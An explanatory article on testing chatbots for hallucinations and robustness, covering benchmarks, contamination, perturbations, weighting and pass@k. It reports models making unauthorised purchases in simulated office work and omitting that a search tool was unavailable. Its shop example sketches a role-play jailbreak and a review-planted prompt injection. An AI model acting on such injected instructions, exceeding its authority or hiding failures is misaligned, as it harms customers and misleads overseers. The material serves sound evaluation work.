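# Testing chatbots for robustness and factual accuracy: malformed and malicious inputs, hallucination rates, and corrections

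## What is tested and how chatbots go wrong

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text. Among other things, developers test these systems for factual accuracy, meaning whether the answers are true, and robustness, meaning whether the answers hold up when the input is full of typos, based on a mistake, or written by someone who wants the system to misbehave. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, lists the two separately, with factuality among the things a system should achieve and robustness among the controls on risk. The distinction makes no difference to a user who gets a false answer, but a tester who measures only one of the two will miss many of the causes of false answers.

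### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the model outputs a special token that marks the end of the answer.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and after the words "The capital of Australia is" the model gives Canberra a made-up probability of 90%, Sydney 8% and everything else 2%. If the software samples from those probabilities, about 8 answers in 100 will name Sydney, in the same fluent tone as the correct ones. A tester who asks once has an 8% chance of seeing this error, and one who asks ten times has about a 57% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.92¹⁰). Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4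 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, describes models as always producing the most likely next word. Developers can set a model up that way, and here it would answer Canberra every time, but when the most likely word is false, the model will repeat the error every time.

No step in this loop looks up facts. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of research on fact-checking, points out that training optimises models for coherent and fitting text rather than accuracy, and that the training text mixes false statements and fiction with the truth. This describes the early stage of training better than the later stages, when developers train models on human ratings and on problems with checkable answers. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. These methods help a great deal, but training and grading still often reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

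People rarely use a bare model. A company that builds a chatbot puts other software around it, and each part can cause a false answer even if the model works well:

- Standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's message. They may contain last year's prices.
- Retrieval, which means finding documents and giving them to the model before it answers. The search may return the wrong page.
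- Tools, such as a calculator or a connection to the order database. The database may return nothing, and the model may fill the gap with a plausible delivery date.
- Filters, which block some inputs and outputs. A filter may stop a harmless question about medicine doses, or cut a warning out of an answer.

Adding search reduces some errors but does not eliminate hallucinations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research products with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates are a poor guide to today's newer products, but these can still fail in the same way.

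A tester therefore measures an exact combination of model, settings, instructions, search tools and filters, and changing any of these can change the result. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas, tested both the chat product and the API, which programmers use to send text to a model directly. It concluded that API tests are not enough to assess how chatbots affect people in the real world. It also found that the same API endpoint completely reversed its behaviour between tests two months apart. A test report that names the model but omits the date and configuration is hard to interpret, and the test may be impossible to repeat.

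### Kinds of wrong answer

A chatbot hallucinates when it presents as fact something that is false, invented, or unsupported by the source it was given. A grader needs different evidence to catch each kind of wrong answer.

- Invented fact. A chatbot reports that the "Parisian Tiger" died out in 1885. There was never any such animal. The example comes from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025).
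- Outdated fact. A chatbot recommends the treatment that a medical guideline favoured until its last revision.
- Misread document. An article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the chatbot's summary has the regulator rejecting it (also from the taxonomy).
- Wrong reasoning. A parcel arrives on 20 March and the customer has 14 days to return it. The chatbot has both facts right and gives the deadline as 5 April. It is 3 April.
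- True statement with a false citation. A chatbot correctly states that judges can fine lawyers for citing cases that do not exist, and supports this with a case that does not exist.

How often a chatbot gives outdated facts depends heavily on when its training data ends. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* tested several models on the same questions about changes in medical guidance. Accuracy rose sharply only for models whose training data probably included the newer guideline, and GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B all exceeded 90%. The models with older data, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, are also weaker in general, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the cutoff date.

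A chatbot can invent a case, which a search of a legal database will expose. It can also cite a real case for something the court never held, an error that *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) calls "misgrounding". Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* describes this kind of error as subtler, since the case turns up in the database and may even concern a related area of law. To catch it, somebody has to open the source and read it.

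Researchers sort most of these errors by factuality, which is agreement with the world, and faithfulness, which is agreement with a supplied document. An answer can have one without the other. For example, if a chatbot exactly repeats a shop's outdated help page, its answer is faithful but false. If it ignores the page and gives the correct rule from its training data, the answer is true but unfaithful.

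Publications define the types of hallucination differently. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) also counts it as a failure of faithfulness when a chatbot breaks the user's instructions or contradicts itself within an answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) splits failures of factuality into contradicting established knowledge, which it calls the most common kind, and fabrication. An older pair of terms distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something that nobody can check against the source. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, keeps those terms but redefines extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the training data. By that definition, a statement that was true when the training data ended but has since become false is not a hallucination.

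The choice of definition changes the measured hallucination rate. Suppose that 6 of 200 answers contain inventions and 8 others contain outdated facts. The rate is 7% under the broad definition and 3% under the one in *HalluLens*. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the general point that differences between results on such benchmarks partly reflect different definitions. An outdated dose can harm someone even if it was once correct, so a tester who adopts the narrow definition should still count outdated answers separately.

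### Accidental, mistaken and hostile inputs

Difficult inputs can be malformed, mistaken or hostile. Malformed inputs contain accidental errors, such as typos, missing words, unfinished sentences, or tables that lost their columns when pasted. Mistaken inputs contain a false premise, something untrue that the question takes for granted. In both cases the sender wants a correct answer, while hostile inputs come from people who want the system to fail. In a jailbreak, the user writes a message meant to make the chatbot do what its safety rules forbid. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document, web page or tool result that the chatbot reads and may wrongly obey. The user may have no part in the attack.

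Consider an invented shop that accepts returns for 30 days, or 14 days for sale items. A customer received headphones from the sale 20 days ago and asks whether they can go back. The correct answer is no, and the shop's chatbot gives it when the question is clear. Here are some ways to get a yes:

- The customer types on a phone and misspells "sale". The search finds only the general returns page, and the chatbot answers that ten days remain. The answer is faithful to that page and false.
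- The customer writes that sale items have the usual 30 days and asks where to send the parcel. The chatbot confirms the 30 days and supplies the address.
- A user who wants a written promise to show the staff sets up a role-play in which the shop's rules do not apply. The chatbot writes that it has approved the refund.
- Someone has planted an instruction in a product review, addressed to any AI system that reads it, to announce that returns stay open for a year. An honest customer asks an ordinary question, the search brings up the review, and the chatbot makes the announcement.

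This chatbot would pass an accuracy test made up only of clear questions, and it would also pass some robustness tests. If a test only checks whether the misspelled question gets the same answer as the clean one, a chatbot that is wrong both times will pass. An injection test that checks only for leaked customer data will miss a false statement about returns. Testers therefore need to include some difficult inputs in every accuracy test and grade the response to every difficult input against a correct answer. The repair also depends on the cause of the error. Fixing the misspelling problem requires better search, while fixing the planted review problem requires changing how the system handles text from strangers. The shop also has a legal reason to fix these errors, since a Munich court has already held a company liable for what its AI search feature stated.

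A tester often cannot tell intent from the text alone. The customer who asserts a 30-day rule may be confused or may be trying to deceive the chatbot. Separating mistakes from attacks is still useful because attackers adapt, and one whose first attempt fails can try another thousand. A failure in one input out of a thousand may therefore be tolerable for misspellings but unacceptable for jailbreaks.

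Current systems have all these kinds of weakness, to very different degrees. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian reasoning test when the questions were in a regional dialect. (Like misspellings, dialect wording is probably less common in training data, though it is not an error.) Stanford HAI also found that jailbreak attempts lowered the safety performance of every model tested. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of seven models in which a user kept repeating a false statement. Depending on the model, 0.08% to 12.3% of responses affirmed it.

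Results like these go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened. The weakened findings included susceptibility to jailbreaks and prompt injection, which has shrunk but not disappeared.

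### Fabricated citations in court

Court filings are an unusually good public record of what chatbots' false answers do in real use, because anyone can check a citation and judges put their findings in writing. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. Two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked about them, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

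The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a worldwide list of such cases. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, the list covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations. It leaves out mere allegations, apart from a few judgment calls, and is not meant to cover every fake citation. The newest total, reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), is 2,334 cases as of 23 November 2026.

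Voss gives a different number, 1,598 cases in US courts by June 2026, but this is almost certainly the worldwide total mislabeled. Charlotin's own page showed 1,455 cases worldwide on 17 May, and freeCodeCamp reported 1,633 in late June. The US count cannot have been as high as 1,598 in June, because the legal-software company Vaquill found only 1,492 American cases, out of 2,184 in total, when it checked the list on 12 October.

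New cases are becoming less frequent. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, but some of it may be due to delays in adding cases. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, yet Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported a total of only 712 around December 2025. Charlotin evidently adds many cases long after they occur, so the counts for recent quarters will probably rise.

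How serious the problem is depends on the total it is measured against. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal-software company Clio, compares more than 955 American cases involving AI hallucinations with roughly 40 million filed since January 2023, a rate of about one in 41,000. This includes only the errors somebody caught. Charlotin does not regard the total as large, "all things considered". *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. They have nobody to check the chatbot's work.

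In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025 alone. In a 2023 experiment, 55% of the citations ChatGPT produced were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models and found that fabricated citations had become rare, though some models still produce them. A tester cannot assume that a particular chatbot rarely invents sources, or that a model that has stopped inventing them represents real ones correctly.

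### The order of work

The tester first chooses prompts, which for the shop are real customer questions, the same questions with typos and false premises, and attacks, each paired with a correct answer. The tester then runs each prompt several times on the system customers will actually use and grades the replies against the correct answers. Developers then correct the search, the instructions, the filters or the model itself, depending on where the errors arose. Finally, the tester reruns the old prompts along with new ones, because a correction can break answers that used to be right. It can also eliminate false answers about returns simply by making the chatbot refuse every question about them.

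## Choosing the prompts: benchmarks, real conversations and user complaints

Before choosing prompts, a tester has to write down exactly which system will receive them and which failures would matter. If either description is vague, the results can be meaningless, however good the prompts are.

### Fixing the system and listing the failures

A model's name is not enough to identify it, because different versions can share a name. In August 2026 OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while its coding product Codex kept the July version under the same name. The July version scored 60.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models help clinicians, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of the model. The August version scored 54.0, according to OpenAI's system card for that update, *GPT-5.6* (2026).

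Part of that gap may come from the reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. For the August release, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest available setting, because that covers the vast majority of use, and its capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Someone testing a shop's chatbot should use the setting its customers will get.

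Standing instructions can matter just as much. In simulated office work in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol took an action it should not have, such as making an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases. When it had instructions on when to ask the user for approval, it did so in 8.0%.

A chatbot's search tool can be on, off or broken, and testers can easily forget the broken case. OpenAI gave models tasks that normally require a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted the final answers that did not mention the missing tool. At maximum reasoning, these made up 77.8% of answers from GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.6% from GPT-6 Astra. The rates are probably lower for ChatGPT users, because OpenAI ran this test without the standing instructions that its products use to discourage such behaviour.

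Testers also have to choose whether to leave the chatbot's filters on. OpenAI runs many of its safety tests with the filters off, to see how the model behaves by itself. A shop mainly needs to know what reaches its customers, which means testing with the filters on. A second run with them off will show how much the shop depends on them.

Setup errors happen even at large companies, which is another reason to save the full configuration with the results. OpenAI published HealthBench scores for Astra on 3 September 2026 and revised them on 22 September after finding a misconfiguration.

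The next step is to list the possible failures in order of seriousness. The shop would put a false promise about refunds near the top, since it may have to honour the promise, and an outdated opening time near the bottom. Refusing to answer a question that the help page covers also belongs on the list. The test then needs prompts that can trigger each failure. Even ten thousand prompts won't expose the error about the headphones if none of them mentions a sale item.

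### Public benchmarks and contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of grading the answers. Public benchmarks are cheap to run, and a tester can compare the score with published scores for other models. Their main weakness is that the questions, and often the answers, are on the web, where developers collect training data. A model trained on the answers can score well without being able to answer new questions of the same kind, a problem researchers call contamination. A chatbot with web search turned on may even find the answer key during the test.

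The Astra card reports results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% and the smaller GPT-6 Luna 43.4%, but OpenAI suspected that the models had seen material about these older flaws in training. On an internal version built from recently disclosed flaws, Sol's best result was 5.5% and Luna solved nothing. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the public version appears to give credit for partial progress while the internal one counts working attacks, and the newer flaws may be harder.

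To detect contamination with factual questions, the tester should write new questions about old facts, match them in difficulty to the benchmark's questions, and compare the chatbot's scores on the two sets. The facts should be old because a question about last month's events mostly tests whether the chatbot can search, or admit that it does not know.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI believes that the original HealthBench, now more than a year old, is close to its noise ceiling, the point at which errors in the test hide real differences between the best models. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, scores rose by 1.3 points on HealthBench and 4.2 on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI also found that gains on the Professional version predicted gains on tests it had held back much better than gains on the original did.

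### Keeping the questions secret

Private questions are less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders have to trust that they are good. A private set can also become a less reliable test as its developer reuses it. If the developer checks every change against the same 500 questions and keeps the changes that raise the score, the system will slowly become specialised in those questions.

Another problem for outside testers is that sending secret questions to a company's model reveals them to the company. Testers have relied on contracts and on promises not to log the prompts. Alternatively, the company can hand over the model. In NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a US government programme, developers volunteer models for testing on hidden data in a closed environment. A company will hesitate to do this with its most valuable models, because anyone who copies the weights (the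 numbers that make up a trained model) has the model.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way around this that Google DeepMind piloted in August 2026. The model and the questions both go into an enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should not be able to read. The model answers the questions there, so the tester never sees the weights and Google never sees the questions. Cryptographic checks let each side verify that its material stays private.

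According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined's PySyft software managed the submission, approval and running of the tests. The auditing organisation AVERI tested the model first, using unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025, so the pilot was mainly a trial of the procedure.

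This looks like a real improvement on a promise not to log prompts, but the enclave ran on Google's own cloud service, and a suspicious tester still has to trust the enclave's design. A complete chatbot would be harder to test this way than a bare model because its web searches would send parts of the questions outside the enclave. Secret questions may also be ones that no user would ask.

### Samples of real conversations

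The most direct way to learn how often users get false answers is to check the answers in a random sample of their conversations. Developers can also use such a sample to test a model before release. OpenAI calls its method deployment simulation. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, replaced the last reply in each with one from the new model, and graded the new replies automatically. OpenAI used the results to predict, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its rules on harassment.

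OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and comparing the results with what had happened. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for a group of behaviours that includes fabricating facts and concealing uncertainty. An error by a factor of 1.5 could turn a true rate of 1% into an estimate of 0.67% or 1.5%, and about half of the categories had larger errors. The method is accurate enough to catch a tenfold increase in fabrication before release but not to confirm a 20% improvement.

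Even a random sample of past conversations has gaps. OpenAI samples only from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and it excludes conversations that contain more than text, such as images. Companies with confidential documents have good reason to opt out, so their questions are probably underrepresented. Since the method replaces only the last reply, it will also miss errors that the new model would have made earlier in the conversation and then built on. Past conversations also lack questions about new events, such as next month's sale.

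Random samples also take a lot of work to grade, because somebody has to research the correct answer to each question. Most of the questions will be easy, so a sample of a few hundred may contain only a handful of the failures at the top of the list. A shop that has not launched its chatbot has no logs. Emails to its customer service staff are a decent substitute, although people probably write them more carefully than they type into a chat window.

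### Conversations that users flagged

Complaints are a much richer source of failures. OpenAI collects ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models flagged as containing factual errors, removes identifying details, and has new models answer them. It reports how often an answer contains any factual error and how often the model repeats the error the user flagged.

The two measures can diverge because a model can stop making the mistake a user flagged but make a different one in the same answer. In July 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 on these conversations but repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. In September, GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. It made substantially fewer errors, and the gains were largest at very low reasoning settings.

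For the August update, OpenAI used three sets of prompts: one representing fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, one from flagged conversations, and one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access looked for errors in the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. GPT-5.6 Luna's were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions but only about 30% lower on the other two sets, so its measured improvement depended on the choice of prompts.

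An earlier release shows a similar pattern. According to *Public evidence library*, a website that traces claims to their sources, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations. In both cases, a company that wanted a good headline could pick the high-stakes figure. A relative reduction also doesn't show how often errors still occur, since a drop from 50% to 20% and a drop from 5% to 2% are both 60% reductions.

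OpenAI warns that error rates on flagged conversations should be much higher than the rates ordinary users experience. A made-up example shows why one can't be calculated from the other. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers and 50,000 of them, or 5%, contain an error. Users notice one error in ten, and flag one in twenty of those they notice, which produces 250 flags. Dividing the flags by all answers gives an error rate of 0.025%, which is 200 times too low. Looking only at the flagged answers gives 100%, if the users were right. To recover the true rate, the tester would need to know what share of errors users notice and what share of those they report, neither of which can be worked out from the flags. The number of flags may also double without any change in accuracy if the company makes the flag button bigger.

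Users miss errors because they mostly ask about things they do not know, and the fluent wording gives them no warning. They are more likely to notice an error if they can compare the answer with something, such as a receipt, their own professional knowledge, or a computer program that crashes. Flagged conversations therefore contain too many noticeable errors and too few that users believe and act on. To find the errors that users missed, an expert has to check a random sample of answers that nobody complained about.

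Testing on flagged conversations can also make a new model look better than it is. If two models each get 300 of the same 10,000 questions wrong, including 100 that both get wrong, they are equally accurate. But on a test built from the older model's 300 failures, the newer model gets only 100 wrong and seems to have eliminated two thirds of the errors. (The real effect is usually smaller, because the older model will get some of its failures right when asked again.) OpenAI says its cases came from users of "prior models" but doesn't name those models, so it is unclear how much this affects its comparisons. The August results are somewhat reassuring, since Sol improved by about as much on the fact-heavy prompts, which did not come from complaints.

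Results on difficult prompts may not carry over to real use. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model on live traffic. OpenAI said it would investigate the difference.

Complaints are still useful for finding and fixing errors. If a customer reports that the chatbot gave the wrong return deadline, the customer's original question should go into the test set permanently.

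### Questions written by experts

Experts can write questions to test for failures that have not happened yet or that users would not notice, and can supply the correct answers. But they write few questions, usually in clean, complete sentences, and choose the topics they consider important.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers on factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance and not spreading misinformation.

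Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But the fact-checkers knew where to look for errors, and they found that several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as applying everywhere, and some gave outdated policies or figures as current. Someone who didn't know that England and Scotland often have different rules would not have written the questions that exposed the first problem, and might have marked the answers as correct.

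Asking the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks was a good way to find inconsistent answers, but it did not make the test broader. Each chatbot gave 1,540 answers to only 22 questions, and a different 22 could have produced different results.

Another investigation by the same charity had different results. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims that were circulating online, and several models responded with misinformation. Some of the difference may come from the models or the dates, but these questions were also much harder because false versions of the story were already online. Full Fact asked both before and after publishing its own articles on the claims, and found misinformation both times. Testing at both times is useful because the errors can have different causes. Before a correction exists, a chatbot with search may find only the false story. Afterwards,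 a wrong answer means that it failed to find the correction or did not use it.

In an October 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sourcing, and major accuracy problems in 20%. News is a demanding subject for chatbots because the facts keep changing. Some assistants, for example, still named Francis as pope after his death. The 45% therefore applies to news questions put to the assistants of mid-2025 and is not an error rate for chatbots in general.

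### Weighting the results by real use

A good test set usually combines several of these sources, which means that it contains far more difficult questions than users ask. The tester can correct for this by sorting the questions into groups, measuring the error rate in each group, and weighting each rate by the group's share of real use:

overall rate = (share₁ × rate₁) + (share₂ × rate₂) + …

Here is an example with invented numbers for a general-purpose chatbot.

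| Type of question | Share of real use | Wrong answers | Contribution to the overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday | 80% | 2% | 1.6 points |
| Specialist | 15% | 12% | 1.8 points |
| Obscure | 5% | 40% | 2.0 points |
| All | 100% | | 5.4% |

The chatbot gives users a wrong answer 5.4% of the time. If the tester wrote 100 questions of each type and simply counted the errors, they would find 54 wrong answers out of 300, or 18%. Both calculations are correct, but only the 5.4% figure estimates the error rate users experience.

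Using 100 questions of each type is still a sensible design. A random sample of 300 would contain only about 15 obscure questions, too few to measure their error rate well, even though they account for more than a third of all errors. The tester can ask extra questions from the rare groups and apply the weights afterwards.

Weighting also changes how large an improvement looks. Suppose a correction halves the error rate on obscure questions, from 40% to 20%. The unweighted rate falls from 18% to 11.3%, a 37% reduction, while the rate weighted by actual use falls from 5.4% to 4.4%, a reduction of about 19%.

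The shares should ideally come from a random sample of real conversations sorted by type. Errors in the shares can change the overall rate a lot. If obscure questions make up 10% of use and everyday ones 75%, the same chatbot's overall rate is 7.3%. A tester who is unsure of the shares should publish the rate for each group so that readers can apply their own shares.

The average is sometimes the wrong measure. If the obscure questions are about drug interactions, for example, a hospital should use the 40% figure for those questions and ignore the 5.4% average.

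## Testing with malformed, reworded and repeated inputs

Testers can reuse questions with known answers to check whether the chatbot's replies depend on details that should not matter. For example, the shop's chatbot may correctly tell one customer that sale headphones can't be returned after 20 days, then tell the next customer the opposite because that customer misspelled a word. Researchers use the term "perturbation" for a change to the question that should not alter the correct answer.

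### The procedure

The tester first asks the clean question several times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier replies cannot influence later ones. The tester then writes variants of the question and checks that each still has the same correct answer. After running every variant as many times as the original, with the same settings, the tester grades all the replies against the answer key.

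Repeating the clean questions matters because chatbots sometimes change their answers even when the input stays the same. Suppose a chatbot answers 180 of 200 clean questions correctly. When typos are added, 16 of those 180 answers become wrong and 6 of the 20 wrong answers become right. Accuracy drops by only 5 percentage points, but 22 answers change. If a second run of the clean questions changes 12 answers, six in each direction, the typos probably explain only about 10 of the 22 changes.

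Here are the main kinds of change, applied to the question about the headphones:

| Change | Example | Correct response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typos | "Can I retrun heaphones from the slae?" | No |
| Odd characters | Emoji, doubled spaces, or Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones | No |
| Mixed languages | Half the question is in Spanish | No, in a language the customer used |
| Irrelevant sentence | The customer adds that it has rained all week | No |
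| Overlong text | The purchase date is in the middle of a 3,000-word email | No |
| Reordered options | The customer asks if the limit is 60, 14 or 30 days, instead of 14, 30 or 60 | 14 days |
| Cut-off text | The message stops after "I bought these headphones in the" | Ask for the rest |
| Unreadable attachment | The purchase date appears only on a blurred receipt | Ask for the date |
| Failed tool call | The order database returns an error | Say that the lookup failed |

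Cut-off messages, blurred receipts and failed lookups leave the chatbot without information it needs, so it should say what is missing. If the tester keeps "no" as the expected answer for these variants, a chatbot that guesses "no" will pass and one that asks for the missing date will fail.

A program can easily add typos, for example by swapping neighbouring letters in 5% of words. Real typos are different, partly because phones often "correct" a misspelling to a different word, so it helps to include some from customer emails too. A misspelled word reaches the model as an unusual series of tokens. Large models are trained on plenty of misspelled text and usually recover the meaning, but a simple keyword search for the misspelled word may find nothing.

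In long messages, the tester should move the fact that determines the answer between the beginning, middle and end, since a chatbot may overlook it in one position but not the others. In multiple-choice questions, the correct option should appear equally often in each position. Otherwise a chatbot that favours the first option will look better or worse than it is.

### Checking that the answer still holds

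A small change to a test question can accidentally turn it into a different question. One wrong letter changes "I have not opened the box" to "I have now opened the box", which matters if the shop takes back only unopened boxes. A tester may add a sentence about a silent left earpiece as irrelevant detail, but customers often have different rights when goods are faulty. Language models are useful for rewording questions, but they may replace "sale item" with "discounted item", which could include full-price goods bought with a voucher.

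To catch such mistakes, someone who has seen neither the original question nor the answer key should answer each variant using the shop's help page. If that person's answer differs from the key, the tester has to drop or repair the variant. This check should come before the test, because testers who later review only the chatbot's failures will remove undeserved failures but leave undeserved passes, which makes the score too high.

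Even specialists write many faulty test questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of simple questions arranged in groups of related prompts. People had solved the first question in each of 251 groups, but an audit still removed 115 groups, or 46%. The reasons included ambiguous prompts, wrong reference answers, grading problems and variants that changed the task.

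The tester should also include a few variants that *do* change the correct answer. For example, a customer who paid full price for the headphones can return them after 20 days. A chatbot that always refuses returns would pass every variant in the table whose correct answer is no, but it would fail this one. Kelly and colleagues found a similar weakness in 8% of wrong answers: the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and ignored a changed detail, or accepted a false premise.

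### Typos in medical messages

The style of a patient's message can affect the medical advice a chatbot gives. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina and colleagues altered patients' messages with typos, extra spaces, and dramatic or uncertain wording, among other changes, while keeping the clinical facts. Four language models then gave 7% to 9% more recommendations to manage the problem at home. The models, which included GPT-4, are old now, so the size of the effect may not apply to current ones, but the shift towards home care is still a useful warning. A tester should record which way each answer changed, because recommendations of too much care and too little care might cancel out in an average.

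Newer models resist such changes better, but their resistance may be improving more slowly than their general ability. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rabanser and colleagues of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. On various benchmarks, the agents' consistency between runs and robustness to perturbations had improved more slowly than their accuracy.

### pass@k and pass^k

Repeated runs raise the question of how to score a chatbot that is right only some of the time. Suppose the tester asks a question *n* times and gets *c* correct answers. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* answers, drawn at random from the *n*, is correct. The measure pass^k is the probability that all *k* are correct:

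pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. With six answers there are 15 ways to choose four. If one of the six is wrong, 5 of those 15 choices avoid it, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33.3%. These are the scores for each possible result:

| Correct answers out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
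| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 100% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 100% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 93.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Raising the observed accuracy to the fourth power instead of using the formula overstates consistency on average when there are so few answers. For five correct answers out of six, it gives 48%.

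A high pass@4 is useful to someone who can recognise a correct answer, such as a programmer who can run four suggested programs and keep one that works. The shop's customer gets one answer and can't check it, so a chatbot that is wrong half the time is bad for that customer even if its pass@4 is 100%.

pass^k is a better measure of whether the shop can depend on an answer, but it means little unless the tester states *k*. A chatbot with an independent 98% chance of being right each time has a pass^4 of 92% and a pass^50 of 36%. The share of customers who get a wrong answer is 2% in both cases, and pass@1 is the measure that shows this.

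### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google published Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026 to test whether leading models can do easy tasks every time. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original prompt, called the seed, and three variants. In one family, the model has to list the colour of the second letter of each word in a picture. One variant uses a neon sign and the third letter, and another asks for the colours of the vowels. The variants are the same kind of task but can have different correct answers, so the benchmark measures whether a model is right across similar tasks, which is harder than giving the same answer when somebody adds a typo.

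The researchers started from mistakes that had spread on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. Each of these seed questions had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four tries. The researchers then kept a variant of a seed only if at least one of seven models failed it. Four people tried each seed without tools, and at least three had to solve it. People answered the seeds in the final benchmark correctly 90.8% of the time.

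The researchers ran each prompt six times on 18 models, with no search tool or standing instructions. Family pass^4 is the estimated probability that a model gets all 16 attempts right, four on each of the four prompts. The table shows results for nine of the models at their highest tested reasoning settings.

| Model | One try (pass@1) | Four tries at one prompt (pass^4) | All 16 tries in a family (family pass^4) |
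| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

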